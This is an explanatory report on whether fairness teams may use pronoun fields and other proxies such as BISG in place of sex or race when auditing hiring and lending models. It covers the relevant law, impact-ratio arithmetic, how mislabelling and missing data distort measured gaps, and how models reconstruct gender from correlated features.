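# Using Pronouns and Other Substitutes for Protected Attributes in AI Fairness Work: What the Law Permits

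## Why would a fairness team use pronouns instead of gender?

Employers, lenders and insurers increasingly use software to score or sort people. Some also employ a fairness team, which checks whether the software treats men and women, or people of different races, unequally. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law limits what a company may do with information about a person's sex or race, and the company's lawyers often tell the fairness team not to use it. The team may then use closely related information that nobody has ruled out, such as pronouns. Most people who enter "she/her" on a form are women, and most who enter "he/him" are men.

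A hypothetical company sells hiring software. A large employer has received 10,000 applications through the company's online form, and a model scores them and selects the top 2,500 for interviews. The form has a gender field, but the lawyers have sent a memo barring the fairness team from using it. They worry that if a rejected applicant sues, keeping a gender column alongside the hiring model will look like evidence that gender drove the result. The form also has an optional pronoun field, which recruiters added so that their emails would address people correctly. The memo does not mention this field, which 6,000 applicants filled in.

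| Pronouns entered | Applicants | Put through to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| he/him | 3,000 | 900 | 30% |
| she/her | 2,800 | 630 | 22.5% |
| they/them or other | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| left blank | 4,000 | 920 | 23% |
| All applicants | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |

Without a pronoun column, the team would have only the bottom row, which is compatible with almost any split between men and women. Suppose half of the 10,000 are women. The 2,500 interviews might go to 1,250 men and 1,250 women, a rate of 25% for both, or to 1,750 men and 750 women, rates of 35% and 15%. The total is the same in both cases, so the team can't work out the split from it. Taking gender out of the model's inputs removes the means of checking for a gap without ruling one out, because a model can pick up gender from correlated data.

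Investigators also run into missing group data. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 American lawsuits and enforcement actions over allegedly biased algorithms and lists missing group data among five problems that researchers could help solve. When the insurer Allstate settled a claim in 2007 that its pricing discriminated by race, it had no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the prospective class members.

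Sex and race are protected attributes, which means the law forbids basing certain decisions on them. (Statutes mostly use the word "sex" where company forms use "gender".) A substitute attribute, or proxy, is data that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are correlated. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) surveys research on fairness when group data is missing. It covers both features that correlate strongly with race or gender and labels that a separate model predicts. The best-known American prediction method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability of a person's race from their surname and address. Applicants enter their own pronouns, so a team doesn't have to predict them, but pronouns still measure gender with some error.

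Both government and industry have taken an interest in substitutes. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites a 2023 British government study that considered them for cases where a company cannot feasibly collect race or sex directly, and an Airbnb project that looks for discrimination without asking users for their protected attributes.

### Two forms of discrimination

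In American law, disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, such as by rejecting a job applicant because she is a woman. Software can do this openly. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, describe a program that an employee of a British medical school wrote in the 1980s to imitate the school's past admissions decisions. To make the imitation accurate, the employee gave applicants negative weights for being female and for being non-Caucasian. The Commission for Racial Equality, then the UK's watchdog on race, concluded that the school had discriminated illegally.

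Disparate impact covers a neutral practice that harms one group more without sufficient justification. For example, a minimum height of 180 cm for a desk job would exclude far more women than men, even though the rule doesn't mention sex. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes three steps for such a claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

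European law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of men and women at work, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably "on grounds of sex" than another in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the criterion and the means are appropriate and necessary. The manager in the example above discriminates directly, and the height rule discriminates indirectly. The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses the same two terms.

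The American and European categories match only roughly. American doctrine describes disparate treatment as intentional, while the directive's definition of direct discrimination does not mention intent. Disparate impact is also now disputed within the US government. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel argued that disparate impact should cover only practices that point strongly to intentional discrimination, a much narrower reading than the one the federal employment agency had applied for decades.

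Engineers tend to work with a cruder version of this. Chien and colleagues observe that machine learning papers often equate disparate treatment with using a protected variable, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. Both equations are wrong, because an unequal outcome may have a good justification, and a protected variable can sit in a database without affecting how anyone is treated. The memo in the invented case relies on much the same simplification, since it bans the gender column however the team plans to use it.

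### The impact ratio

Auditors usually measure a gap with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the invented case, the impact ratio for applicants with she/her pronouns is 22.5% divided by 30%, or 0.75.

New York City has written this formula into law. Its Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). In the notice's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. Another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown are excluded from the calculation, but the employer must publish how many there were. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores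 above the median of the whole sample.

A ratio below 0.8 is the customary warning sign. This threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which remain in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. The numbers are small in New York's example, where the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90. In the invented case, with around 3,000 people in each group, a difference of 7.5 percentage points would almost never arise by chance. The EU directive sets no numerical threshold.

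### Rules on collecting and rules on acting

Lawyers who bar a gender field may be worried about whether the company can legally ask applicants for their gender and keep the answers, or about whether it can legally let gender affect who gets an interview. These are quite different concerns, but people often confuse them.

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), a study of how fairness practitioners cope with missing group data, distinguishes between collecting protected attributes and using them in decisions. Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is likely to hinder companies in obtaining and storing many attributes, and it was unclear what exceptions might apply to fairness work. The study also leaves open whether discrimination law lets a company use those attributes in its decisions. The two issues overlap, since data protection law also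 restricts how a company uses the data it holds. In American credit law, according to Chien and colleagues, the ban on considering protected attributes in a credit transaction works as a ban on collecting them.

Under American employment law, by contrast, employers are supposed to know each applicant's sex but not base hiring decisions on it. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of their selection results by sex and race, with safeguards against misuse. An employer without these records may be worse off because, under the EEOC text, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing data if a group is underrepresented in the job.

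It is unclear how long this will last. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unconstitutional because, it said, they push employers towards race-based decisions. The following month OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, removed them from its own hiring rules, and in October Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to scrap a rule from 1966 under which big employers file an annual report that breaks down their workforce by sex, race and ethnicity, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026). New York's audit rule takes its categories from that report.

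However, ending a duty to report the data would not ban employers from holding it. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Commissioner Kotagal objected to the proposal because employers would still need group data for disparate impact analyses, self-checks and new state laws. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, responded by citing the Justice Department's opinion.

A substitute attribute can comply with a rule on collecting data and still violate a rule on using it. If the rule is "do not hold applicants' gender", a pronoun field may comply with its wording. A rule against treating people differently because of sex is harder to get around this way, because it concerns the reason for the treatment, whatever the column is called. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give a simple example. A company wants to reject applicants of a certain ethnicity, notices that ethnicity correlates with postal code, and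 rejects by postal code. Employers routinely ask for addresses without objection, but this company has still set out to discriminate by ethnicity and hidden it. It could hide this better by using a combination of car model, neighbourhood and year of birth.

The postal-code company is an easy example because it acts in bad faith. The fairness team wants the opposite result, and whether its good purpose matters depends heavily on how it uses the pronouns.

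### Three uses of the pronoun field

The easiest way to tell the uses apart is by when they occur: after the model has made its selections, while the team is building the model, or while the model is scoring a live applicant.

**Testing** happens after the model has made its 2,500 selections. Until then, the team keeps the pronoun field in a separate file. It then joins the pronouns to the selections, computes the rates in the table above, finds the ratio of 0.75 and writes a report. No applicant's result changes because of the pronouns they entered.

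**Correcting** happens while the team builds or chooses a model. The team might retrain the model with a penalty that grows with the gap between the selection rates for he/him and she/her applicants. Or it might train twenty versions, discard those that predict job performance poorly, and keep the one with the smallest gap. A model that performs about as well as the original with smaller gaps between groups is called a less discriminatory algorithm. Chien and colleagues think it likely that such models often exist, because many models that work differently internally can be almost equally accurate but treat groups differently.

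Suppose the replacement selects 840 of the he/him applicants (28%) and 728 of the she/her applicants (26%), so the ratio of the rates is now 0.93. The new model never receives pronouns when it scores an application, but sixty fewer he/him applicants get an interview because the team looked at pronouns when it picked the model. Much of the legal argument over correcting is about how to describe what happened to those sixty places.

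**Deciding** means that an applicant's own pronouns affect that applicant's own result. The team could feed the field to the model as an input, and the model might learn to mark she/her applicants down, much as the medical school's program marked down women. The team could also adjust the results after scoring, by adding three points to every she/her application or setting a lower pass mark for that group. This would be meant to help, but two people with identical applications would be treated differently because they typed different pronouns. Title VII bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011), but it does not list pronouns.

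The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta over housing ads on Facebook shows that using protected characteristics for testing can be separated in practice from using them to make decisions. As Chien and colleagues report, Meta had to stop using characteristics such as race and gender to target the ads. It also had to build a system to reduce the differences, by sex and by estimated race, between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who actually saw it. For race, Meta was to measure those differences with a substitute, a privacy-protecting version of BISG.

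## How well do pronouns measure gender gaps?

In the invented hiring case, the impact ratio of 0.75 compares applicants who entered she/her with applicants who entered he/him, but the fairness team wants to compare women with men. The ratio could be off because some applicants' pronouns don't match the category the team has in mind, and because 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants left the field blank. Mismatched pronouns usually cause a modest, predictable error, while blank fields can completely hide a large gap.

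### What a pronoun records

"Women" might mean people with a female sex marker on their documents, people who identify as women, or people whom a recruiter takes for women. These definitions classify most applicants the same way, but some record-keepers no longer assume that they will. The data model in *Gender harmony*, which builds on the HL7 standards for exchanging health records, has separate entries for gender identity, recorded sex or gender, sex for clinical use, name to use, and pronouns.

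A pronoun field that applicants fill in themselves most closely measures gender identity. A transgender woman who enters she/her is counted as a woman, which is correct for an audit of gender identity but not for one of sex recorded at birth. The difference could matter in the UK, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex.

The team can learn very little from the pronoun field about the 200 applicants who entered they/them or something else, and a comparison of "she" with "he" leaves them out. Some may be non-binary, and others may be women or men who prefer not to signal their gender. The model advanced 50 of them, or 25%, but with so few people the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. That range includes both the 30% rate for he/him and the 22.5% rate for she/her.

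Researchers who can't get pronouns from a form often take them from text about the person, such as an online biography. Those pronouns are the writer's choice, and the writer can be wrong. In *Experiences of Transgender People Reviewing Their Electronic Health Records, a Qualitative Study*, every participant with access to their records reported that clinicians had misgendered them there. One participant's psychiatric clinicians did so in every note, even though the correct pronouns were listed at the top.

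Software also has trouble with pronouns other than "he" and "she". *AboutMe* (2024) searched 10.3 million web pages on which people or organisations describe themselves. It couldn't separate the singular "they" from the plural, and it estimated that only about 21 pages used newer pronouns such as "xe", a figure it considered probably too low. Pronoun labels taken from text therefore tend to be limited to "he" and "she".

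Guessing gender from a first name requires neither a form nor a biography, but it can be much less reliable. *Fair and Faithful Processing of Referring Expressions in English*, a doctoral thesis (Gautam, 2026), reviews the evidence. Lockhart and colleagues compared the results of tools that infer gender and race from names with what nearly 20,000 social science authors said about themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86% depending on the tool, and reached 100% for some subgroups. Names like Alex don't clearly indicate gender in the US, and many Chinese names no longer do when written in the Latin alphabet. An analyst can drop everyone with such a name, which skews the sample, or assign the more likely gender, which misclassifies everyone else with that name. Non-binary people are nearly always mislabelled because most of the tools have no category for them.

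Gautam considers it unacceptable to infer real people's identities from their names, but accepts studies of how others perceive a name. A hiring audit may well be meant to measure perception, since a recruiter who has never met an applicant can only react to what the application suggests. Eames (2025), in *How Does the Intersection of Sex and Nonbinary Gender Identity Affect Hiring*, sent employers fictitious résumés that listed they/them pronouns under either a male or a female first name. Employers in male-dominated occupations penalised the female names, and employers in female-dominated occupations penalised the male ones, much as they did with other applicants. Sorting these applicants by first name would reveal this pattern, but an audit that sorted them by pronoun would miss it because they would all be in one "they" group.

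### Bias in Bios

Much of the research on gender bias in recruitment software relies on pronouns from third-person text. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built the dataset that made this common. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name and then said the person "is a" nurse, surgeon or other occupation. This gave them 397,340 English biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers.

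People often write their own professional biographies in the third person, so the researchers treated the pronouns as "(likely) self-identified binary gender". They acknowledged that a binary label erases people who don't fit it, and that they couldn't be sure the subjects had written the biographies. The dataset excluded biographies with neither "he" nor "she".

The researchers then removed the sentence that named the occupation and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. A recruiter might use such a model to find candidates online. The researchers tried three types: one that uses only which words appear, one that averages numerical representations of the words, and a neural network that processes the words in order. To measure bias, they compared true positive rates, the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly places there.

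The word-based model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the model identified correctly, so a recruiter relying on it would see a field even more male than it is. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the model did at recognising them compared with men (correlation 0.85). In occupations dominated by women, it did worse at recognising men.

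Next, the researchers deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text and trained the models again. Overall accuracy barely changed. The gaps shrank, but some remained large, and the correlation for the word-based model fell only to 0.74. Other models could still predict a person's gender from the remaining text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, in a sample where chance would give 50%.

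The researchers removed the pronouns from the text that the occupation model read, but kept them in a separate column to measure its results. Without that column, they could not have found that the gaps remained. The fairness team's separate pronoun file serves the same purpose.

Still, a she/he label can't show differences within each group. *Are You Man Enough?* (2021) uses the same biographies to examine differences among women. The researchers trained a model to tell "she" biographies from "he" biographies and used its score to measure how feminine the writing was. In male-dominated occupations, women whose biographies had more masculine wording were more likely to have their occupation recognised. The researchers then applied a common repair, which adjusts a model's outputs after training until the two groups' true positive rates match. The gap between "she" and "he" fell to zero, so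 an audit by pronoun would have passed the model. But the preference for masculine wording stayed exactly the same, because the repair doesn't reorder people within a group.

### Pronouns as test words

Researchers also use pronouns to test language software. Winogender Schemas, a 2018 test set, contains sentences such as "The cashier told the customer that her card was declined." The software has to work out whose card it was. Researchers have counted it as gender bias if the software makes more mistakes when "she" refers to a surgeon than when "he" does.

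*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found that the original test set covered the forms of each pronoun unevenly, with 89 sentence templates for forms like "he" and only 4 for forms like "him". The researchers wrote a balanced set of 1,440 sentences and tested several systems on it. Every system did worst on forms like "him" and "her". The direction of bias could also change with the form. SpanBERT-base, for example, linked "them" to a manager too often and "their" too rarely. The occupations for which a model showed bias also differed between forms of the same pronoun. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), the overlap between any two forms never exceeded 0.29.

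If "she" and "her" measured the same gender bias, those lists should have been much more alike. Gautam and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat pronoun bias as distinct from gender bias and justify any inference from one to the other. In the later thesis, Gautam calls pronouns "a noisy stand-in for gender".

Some of the disagreement may come from the test itself. It has only one pair of sentences for each occupation and form, and models can change their answers after small rewordings, as the researchers point out. The criticism also applies more to tests of language models than to a form field, because the fairness team needs to know what happened to the people who entered "her" rather than how its model handles the word.

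Sometimes the pronoun itself matters. Two specialised systems in the WINOPRON tests did far worse than chance on "xe", and people who use that pronoun have reason to care, whatever their gender. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* gives a similar example from software that detects toxic comments. Dialect may explain that software's errors better than race does, although a legal audit might still have to look at race.

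### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose the model selects a share M of the men and a share W of the women. Among the she/her applicants, a fraction a are women and the rest are men. Among the he/him applicants, a fraction b are men and the rest are women. Suppose also that pronouns make no difference to the outcome once gender is fixed, so that the model selects women at the rate W whichever pronouns they entered, and men at the rate M. The two groups then have these selection rates:

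she/her rate = a × W + (1 − a) × M

he/him rate = b × M + (1 − b) × W

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap that the team will measure:

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × (M − W)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.97, the multiplier is 0.92, so a true gap of 10 percentage points appears in the data as 9.2. The multiplier would be 1 if the pronouns were always right and 0 if they were no better than coin flips, in which case the data would show no gap.

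Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) proved a matching result in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. Under the same assumption, the error is at most the true gap times the sum of the two mislabelled shares. Here that limit is 10 × (0.05 + 0.03), or 0.8 points.

A team that knows a and b can calculate the true gap from the measured one. In the invented case, dividing the measured gap of 7.5 points by 0.92 gives a true gap of about 8.2 points and lowers the impact ratio from 0.75 to 0.73. A correction this small can still move a ratio across the 0.8 threshold. If the model selected 30% of men and 23.7% of women, the true ratio would be 0.79, but the pronoun data would show 0.81.

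The multiplier also depends on the gender mix of the applicants. Suppose that 2% of women and 2% of men end up in the wrong group. With equal numbers of each, a and b are both 0.98, and a 10-point gap is measured as 9.6 points. If the job is in engineering and only 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are women, the she/her group contains 980 women and 180 men. Then a falls to 0.84, and the same gap is measured as 8.4 points. The error rate is still 2%, but with so many more men applying, misplaced men make up a larger share of the she/her group. The team therefore can't use another employer's values of a and b without checking that the two sets of applicants are similar, and the only way to measure a and b is to ask some people about their gender.

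The formula fails if the pronouns themselves affect the outcome. *Taryn versus Taryn (she/her) versus Taryn (they/them)* (Eames, 2024) describes an experiment in which each job posting received two fictitious résumés, one with pronouns under the name and one without. Listing they/them cut positive responses by 5.4 to 5.5 percentage points, according to the University of Toronto Department of Economics' *pronoun disclosure and discrimination on the job search*. Eames found little evidence of a penalty for he/him or she/her when they matched the first name. The assumption that pronouns don't affect the outcome may therefore be roughly right for most applicants, but it is wrong for people who use "they" if the decision-maker can see their pronouns.

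### What blank fields can hide

The formula also covers only people who entered "she" or "he". In a new example with invented numbers, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and a fifth of each group declare their pronouns, always accurately. The model selects half of the men whether or not they declare, half of the women who declare, and 36% of the women who don't.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
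|---|---|---|---|
| Men who declare | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Women who declare | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Men who leave it blank | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Women who leave it blank | 800 | 288 | 36% |
| All men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| All women | 1,000 | 388 | 38.8% |

The true impact ratio is 38.8 divided by 50, or 0.776, which is below the warning line. In the declared data, the ratio is exactly 1.0. The error formula predicts no error because a and b are both 1. The gap disappears, even though men and women declare at the same rate, because the women who declare fare differently from the women who don't.

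This could easily happen, since people who share their pronouns are not a random sample. In a 2022 YouGov poll of Americans, 40% of Republicans but only 10% of Democrats said that people should generally not display their pronouns unless asked. Sharing could plausibly vary with age, profession and region too, and a hiring model may respond to any of these through the rest of the application. Online posts in which people state their gender have the same problem. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025), which documents a large collection of such text, reports that 5–8% of the self-descriptions were transgender and 1–2% non-binary. The researchers caution that these are shares of the posts that mention gender, not population estimates, and that analysts should treat a post that doesn't mention it as missing data.

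The team can at least compare people who left the field blank with people who filled it in. In the example above, the model selects 43% of the blank group and 50% of the rest. This comparison doesn't show whether men or women in the blank group are selected less often, because the group's rate would still be 43% if the figures for its men and women were swapped.

In the original hiring case, the model selected 23% of applicants who left the pronoun field blank and about 26% of those who filled it in. Suppose that all the declared pronouns are accurate and that the 4,000 blanks are 2,200 women and 1,800 men. The model selected 920 of them. If all 920 were men, the overall selection rates would be 12.6% for women and 37.9% for men, a ratio of 0.33. If all 920 were women, the rates would be 31% for women and 18.8% for men, so men would be disadvantaged, with a ratio of 0.60. Both extremes are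 unlikely, but both are consistent with the pronoun data.

New York makes employers publish the count of unknowns, which lets readers judge how much room for error remains. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that missing labels can change the repair an audit recommends as well as the gap it reports. It adds that auditors should disclose how much the recommendation normally varies from run to run. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether missing labels or ordinary noise changed the result.

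Recruiting more volunteers may not fix the problem, because they may differ in the same way from the people who still don't answer. Following up with a random sample of those who left their pronouns blank would be more useful, provided that most of the sample answers.

### How BISG estimates race

Researchers have studied errors in substitutes for race far more closely than errors in using pronouns to infer gender. They know most about BISG, a method American regulators have used in lending cases to estimate race from surname and address.

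BISG starts with census tables showing how people with a given surname describe their race. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two groups, that 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. BISG then uses the share of each group that lives in the person's neighbourhood, say 1 in every 100,000 White Americans and 9 in every 100,000 Black Americans. It multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for Black. It then divides each product by their sum, 4.2, so that the probabilities add up to one. The result is a 14% probability that the person is White and an 86% probability that the person is Black.

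In general, for a surname s, a neighbourhood g and a race r:

P(r given s and g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Multiplying the figures like this is correct only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. That condition fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. A variant called BIFSG adds a third factor for first name, which requires the same kind of assumption.

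An auditor can then assign each person the most probable race, or count each person fractionally, for example as 0.14 of a White applicant and 0.86 of a Black one. Some auditors assign a race only when its probability is above a chosen cutoff. Chen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the measured disparity can depend heavily on that cutoff.

### When the errors follow the outcome

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang compared estimated race with self-reported race for 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina ZIP codes. The state's voter register includes names and self-reported race. The researchers estimated each voter's race with BIFSG and assigned each voter a car insurance premium equal to the average monthly price for a standard driver of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. Race could therefore affect the premium only through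 ZIP code, age and gender.

Of the voters BIFSG labelled Black, 73.9% had reported that they were Black, and of those it labelled White, 86.1% had reported that they were White. Despite these fairly high percentages, BIFSG labelled almost a third of the Black voters as White (140,072 of 433,825).

The researchers then measured how much more each group would pay than White voters, once with reported race and once with estimated race. They also calculated how much mislabelling alone would change these gaps if it were unrelated to the premium among people of the same race.

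| Extra monthly premium compared with White voters | Reported race | Effect of mislabelling alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The middle column shows the shrinkage the pronoun formula predicts. White voters were the largest group and had the lowest premiums, so each White voter mislabeled as a member of another group lowered that group's average premium towards the White average. Applying the two-group formula to Black and White voters alone gives a multiplier of 0.66 and a gap of $1.76, close to the $1.71 the researchers found with all five groups.

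With estimated race, however, the gap for Black voters was $3.42, about 29% too large. This happened because both the labelling errors and the premiums depended on location. In a ZIP code where one race predominates, BIFSG tends to give people the label of the local majority. Black voters in mostly White areas were therefore more likely to be labelled White, and those labelled Black came disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher. Controls for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment reduced the gaps, but the gap for Black voters was still about 30% too large with estimated race ($2.27, compared with $1.74 with reported race).

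This test is especially hard for BIFSG because the researchers set the premiums by ZIP code, and BIFSG also relies on location. But Xin and colleagues cite other studies with errors in both directions. BISG overstated racial disparities in two analyses of mortgage data and understated them in a study of loan approvals.

Pronoun errors have no built-in connection to address, but they could still be correlated with the outcome. If a hiring model gives recent graduates higher scores, and recent graduates are more likely to enter their pronouns, the declared data will over-represent people with high scores. The formula assumes no such correlation, and without that assumption even a perfect fairness score measured with the substitute proves little. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model can be fair across groups predicted from people's data and still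 be unfair across the real groups.

### Correcting for the errors

An auditor who doesn't know the error rates can report a range instead of a single figure. Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022 that data with only a substitute for race or sex generally aren't enough to determine a disparity. They also showed how to calculate every value consistent with the data, much like the range in the hiring case, which runs from 0.33 in one direction to 0.60 in the other. Such a range reflects the uncertainty accurately, but it can be too wide to act on.

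Stronger assumptions narrow the range of possible disparities. BIRDiE, a method McCartan and colleagues developed for BISG, corrects the measured disparity by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This assumption could fail if, for example, a lender treats people differently because of their surnames.

In 2022, when Meta and Twitter were already using predicted race to check their products, Zhu and colleagues proposed combining three substitutes and inferring their error rates from how often the three agreed. An example with gender shows why the method needs three. If three programs each guess whether a person is a man or a woman, their answers can form eight patterns, from three "man" guesses to three "woman" guesses. The frequencies of the patterns must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent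 numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of women, and each program's error rates for women and for men. Two programs would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

For this to work, each substitute has to be more accurate than a coin flip, and the three have to make their mistakes independently. The researchers tried the method on COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants and whether they reoffended. They used three programs that predict race from names, with an average accuracy of about 69%. Disparities calculated directly from these predictions were off by 41% to 60%. For the simple difference in prediction rates between Black and other defendants, the better version of the three-way correction cut the error to between 11% and 31%. A second version, which estimated the error rates separately for each prediction the model made, did little better than no correction for some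 models. Since all three programs use the same names, they are likely to misclassify the same people.

In their other experiment, on photographs of faces, the researchers generated two of the three substitutes themselves and added random errors, which made independence much easier to achieve. At 58% accuracy, the uncorrected difference was off by 78% and the corrected one by 9% or 20%, depending on the version of the correction. At 82% accuracy, the uncorrected difference was off by only 7%, and one version of the correction increased the error.

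The researchers recommend the method when a substitute is wrong at least 15% of the time or the model is highly biased. The method would help less with a pronoun field that is right for 95% of the people who fill it in. It would also be hard to find two more substitutes with independent errors. First names and titles such as "Ms" are the obvious candidates, but someone who has changed their pronouns has often changed those too.

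Zhu and colleagues also found that a bad substitute can lead a team to choose the wrong model. On the COMPAS data, a random forest model looked fairer than a decision tree when they used predicted race, but the decision tree was fairer by actual race. The mislabelling must have affected the two models differently, because shrinking both gaps by the same proportion would have kept the models in the same order. A fairness team that trains twenty models and keeps the one with the smallest gap between she/her and he/him runs the same risk if the people who left the field blank fare differently under each model.

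## How does a model discriminate through a substitute attribute?

In the invented hiring case, the lawyers' memo bans only the gender field, so a developer could leave the pronoun field in the model's inputs. The model could then reproduce nearly all of the difference between men and women that it would have learned from the gender field. Also deleting the pronouns would help, but other parts of an application carry information about gender too.

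### How a model rebuilds gender

Suppose the company trains its model on 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally good qualifications. Recruiters hired 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The model learns to estimate the probability that the recruiters would have hired each person, and the company uses that estimate as a score. If gender is an input, men score 40% and women score 20%.

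Now the developer deletes gender but keeps pronouns. Among the women, 960 entered she/her and 40 entered he/him. Among the men, 960 entered he/him and 40 entered she/her. Recruiters hired 208 of the 1,000 she/her applicants (192 women and 16 men) and 392 of the 1,000 he/him applicants. The model therefore scores the two groups at 20.8% and 39.2%, a gap of 18.4 percentage points, compared with 20 points by gender.

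Next, the developer deletes pronouns too. The only input left is whether the applicant took a career break, which 400 of the women and 100 of the men did. Suppose the recruiters ignored career breaks and hired 20% of women and 40% of men, whether or not they had taken one. They hired 120 of the 500 people with a break (24%) and 480 of the 1,500 without one (32%), because most of the people with a break were women. The model therefore scores applicants with a break 8 percentage points lower, even though breaks never affected anyone's chances.

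A career break alone is a weak guide to gender, since most of the women didn't take one. The average scores are now 28.8% for women and 31.2% for men. But a real application has dozens of such features, and together they can indicate gender much more reliably. A career break is four times as common among these women as among the men. If the same is true of a certain hobby and a certain degree subject, and the three are unrelated among people of the same gender, then someone with all three is 64 times as likely to be a woman as a man. Nobody has to program the model to use these combinations, because training adjusts it to fit past decisions, and any combination of features that tracks gender improves the fit. This is how gaps could persist in *Bias in Bios* after the researchers deleted names and pronouns.

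In this example, the correlation with gender does harm only because the recruiters were biased. If they had hired 30% of both groups, career breaks would be just as common among women, but the model would give them no weight. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues tested this kind of interaction on seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones, and varied how well the other features predicted group membership. Substitutes combined with biased outcomes could do far more harm than having too few examples of the group, which mattered less than researchers usually assume.

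### Deliberate and accidental substitutes

Some people choose a substitute because it tracks a protected attribute. The Danish job site Jobindex has no gender on record for people who registered a CV after September 2021, so *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) assigned each of them the most common gender for their first name. According to the paper, LinkedIn infers gender from first names and pronouns. Both use substitutes for measurement, whereas an employer who rejects applicants by postal code to avoid an ethnic group uses one to discriminate.

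In other cases, nobody chooses the substitute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses a dataset of German credit applicants to describe Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good risk. His age, savings, loan length, marital status and reason for borrowing are enough to guarantee that rating. This explanation leaves out gender, but Yahya is single and wants a car loan, and the dataset contains no single women who want one. Among the applicants in the data, the explanation can therefore apply only to men.

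An 8-point penalty for career breaks could come from a manager who wanted fewer women or from a training run that nobody examined, and the finished model may look identical in both cases. An investigator needs emails, design documents and test results to tell them apart. A developer who discovers that the penalty stands in for gender and leaves it in place falls awkwardly between the two.

### Three ways to detect a substitute

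**Predicting the protected attribute.** Ceccon and colleagues train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other features, and measure its success by the area under the curve (AUC). For gender, this is the chance that the second model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher probability of being a woman than a randomly chosen man, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(woman's estimate > man's estimate) + ½ × P(tie)

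An AUC of 0.5 means the substitute predicts gender no better than a coin flip, and an AUC of 1 means it predicts gender perfectly. In the example, the woman has a career break and the man doesn't in 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of pairs. In another 58%, both have a break or neither does, and these pairs count as half. The AUC for career breaks is therefore 0.36 + 0.29 = 0.65, compared with 0.96 for pronouns.

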